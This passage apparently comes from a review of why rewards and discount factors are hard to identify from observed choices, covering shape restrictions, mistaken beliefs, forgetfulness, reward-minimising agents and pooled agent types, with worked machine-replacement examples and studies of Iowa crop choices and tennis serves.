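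Hao and colleagues use weaker knowledge, such as that a reward rises with some variable or has diminishing returns. By their count, an analyst with J states needs J + 1 additional restrictions to determine both the rewards and β, and an anchor provides J of them. Restrictions on the shape of the reward can replace the anchor entirely, and sometimes they determine β even when many rewards still fit.

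One example uses crop choices on fields in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who plant corn after corn about 40% of the time, assuming that rewards rise with market profitability puts β between 0.681 and 0.848, which excludes the values most studies assume. But shape restrictions can also be uninformative. In our machine example, assuming that worn machines cost at least as much to run as good ones rules out no value of β.

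All these results take the distribution of the taste shocks as known. Abbring and Daljord cite Norets and Tang's finding that if the analyst assumes almost nothing about this distribution, every discount factor again fits the data, even when the form of the reward is known.

### Mistaken beliefs

The Bellman equation contains the agent's expectations about the next state, but the analyst estimates them from the next states that actually occurred, as GLADIUS does when it fits ζ to the recorded next states. Rawat and Rust point out that even methods that never estimate P assume the agent's beliefs are correct.

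Suppose the machine's owner thinks that a good machine has a 20% chance of wearing out in a month, when the true chance is 50%. Replacement costs 5 in both states, and the owner is right about everything else. The anchor calculation gives r(good, keep) = −3.42 with the owner's beliefs, but −3.12 with the true probability, which the analyst uses. Both values fit the records perfectly, because an owner who underestimates the risk of wear behaves just like one whose good machines are cheaper to run.

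The two explanations lead to different predictions if someone tells the owner the true figure. The analyst's model predicts no change, since it assumes the owner already knew it. In fact the owner would keep good machines 77% of the time instead of 80%, and worn ones 45% instead of 40%, because they would expect a replacement to wear out sooner than they had thought.

An analyst who knows the reward can infer the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer from the direction of the serves how the players think each serve affects their chances. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. Few settings have a reward as clear as this, and when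 both the reward and the beliefs are unknown, different combinations of the two can explain the same choices.

### Systematic mistakes

A softmax agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses by making it, but people also make mistakes that don't follow this pattern. Suppose the owner forgets to inspect the machine in a quarter of all months, keeps it by default in those months, and doesn't expect to forget again. When the owner does inspect the machine, they must keep a good one (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75 = 73% of the time and a worn one (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20% of the time.

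Applying the anchor calculation to these deliberate choices gives running costs of 3.49 and 5.40. An analyst who treats every month's outcome as a deliberate choice gets 3.12 and 4.42, and so mistakes forgetfulness for tolerance of worn machines. A monthly reminder would reduce the keeping rate for worn machines from 40% to 20%, but the fitted model would predict no effect.

The method also assumes that the agent seeks the highest total reward. A perverse owner could follow the same equations but seek the lowest. If replacement costs 5, running costs of 6.88 for good machines and 5.58 for worn ones would make this owner behave exactly like the ordinary one. The two would still behave alike if machines wore out differently. A surcharge on replacement would distinguish them, because the perverse owner would replace machines more often. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour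 alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how it fails to get it. The surcharge test also uses the knowledge that a higher price lowers the reward.

The perverse owner is implausible, but people often depart from the assumptions in milder ways. Abbring and Daljord mention that a bias towards the present often fits the data better than a constant discount factor. Rawat and Rust remark that if a chess program can beat every human, people cannot be perfect optimisers, and that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited abilities. One exception is a model by Hoiles and colleagues (2020), in which attention has a cost. They test whether some combination of reward and attention cost could explain the agent's choices. Their model is more flexible, but the analyst still has to assume something about how people decide.

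### Several kinds of agent in one dataset

Records often combine the choices of people with different reward functions. Suppose half of the machines belong to patient users, who keep good machines 95% of the time and worn ones 70% of the time. The other half belong to fussy users, who keep good machines 65% of the time and worn ones 10% of the time. Every user receives a reward of −5 for replacing a machine, and the discount factor β is 0.9.

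| | Keeping rates (good, worn) | Running costs (good, worn) | Extra cost of a worn machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient users | 95%, 70% | 1.25, 2.54 | 1.29 |
| Fussy users | 65%, 10% | 3.96, 6.35 | 2.39 |
| Pooled records | 75%, 52% | 3.58, 4.32 | 0.74 |

The pooled estimate of the extra cost is lower than the figure for either group, so it isn't a weighted average of the two. Patient users hold on to worn machines, so they account for 70% of the months with a worn machine but only 35% of those with a good one, and this change in the mix of users hides much of the effect of wear.

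Unlike the other mistakes, wrongly assuming that all owners have the same reward can be detected in the records. If they did, the chance of keeping a worn machine would be 52% whatever the owner did before. In the mixed population, it is 67% for an owner who also kept a worn machine the month before. An analyst can check this only by keeping each owner's rows together. The loss treats every row (s, a, s') separately, so minimising it would not reveal the pattern.

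Hao and colleagues deal with this by sorting the Iowa fields into unobserved types, each with its own reward and discount factor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that after an analyst separates the types and estimates a policy for each, every type still has one free number per state. Each type therefore needs its own anchor, which can be wrong.
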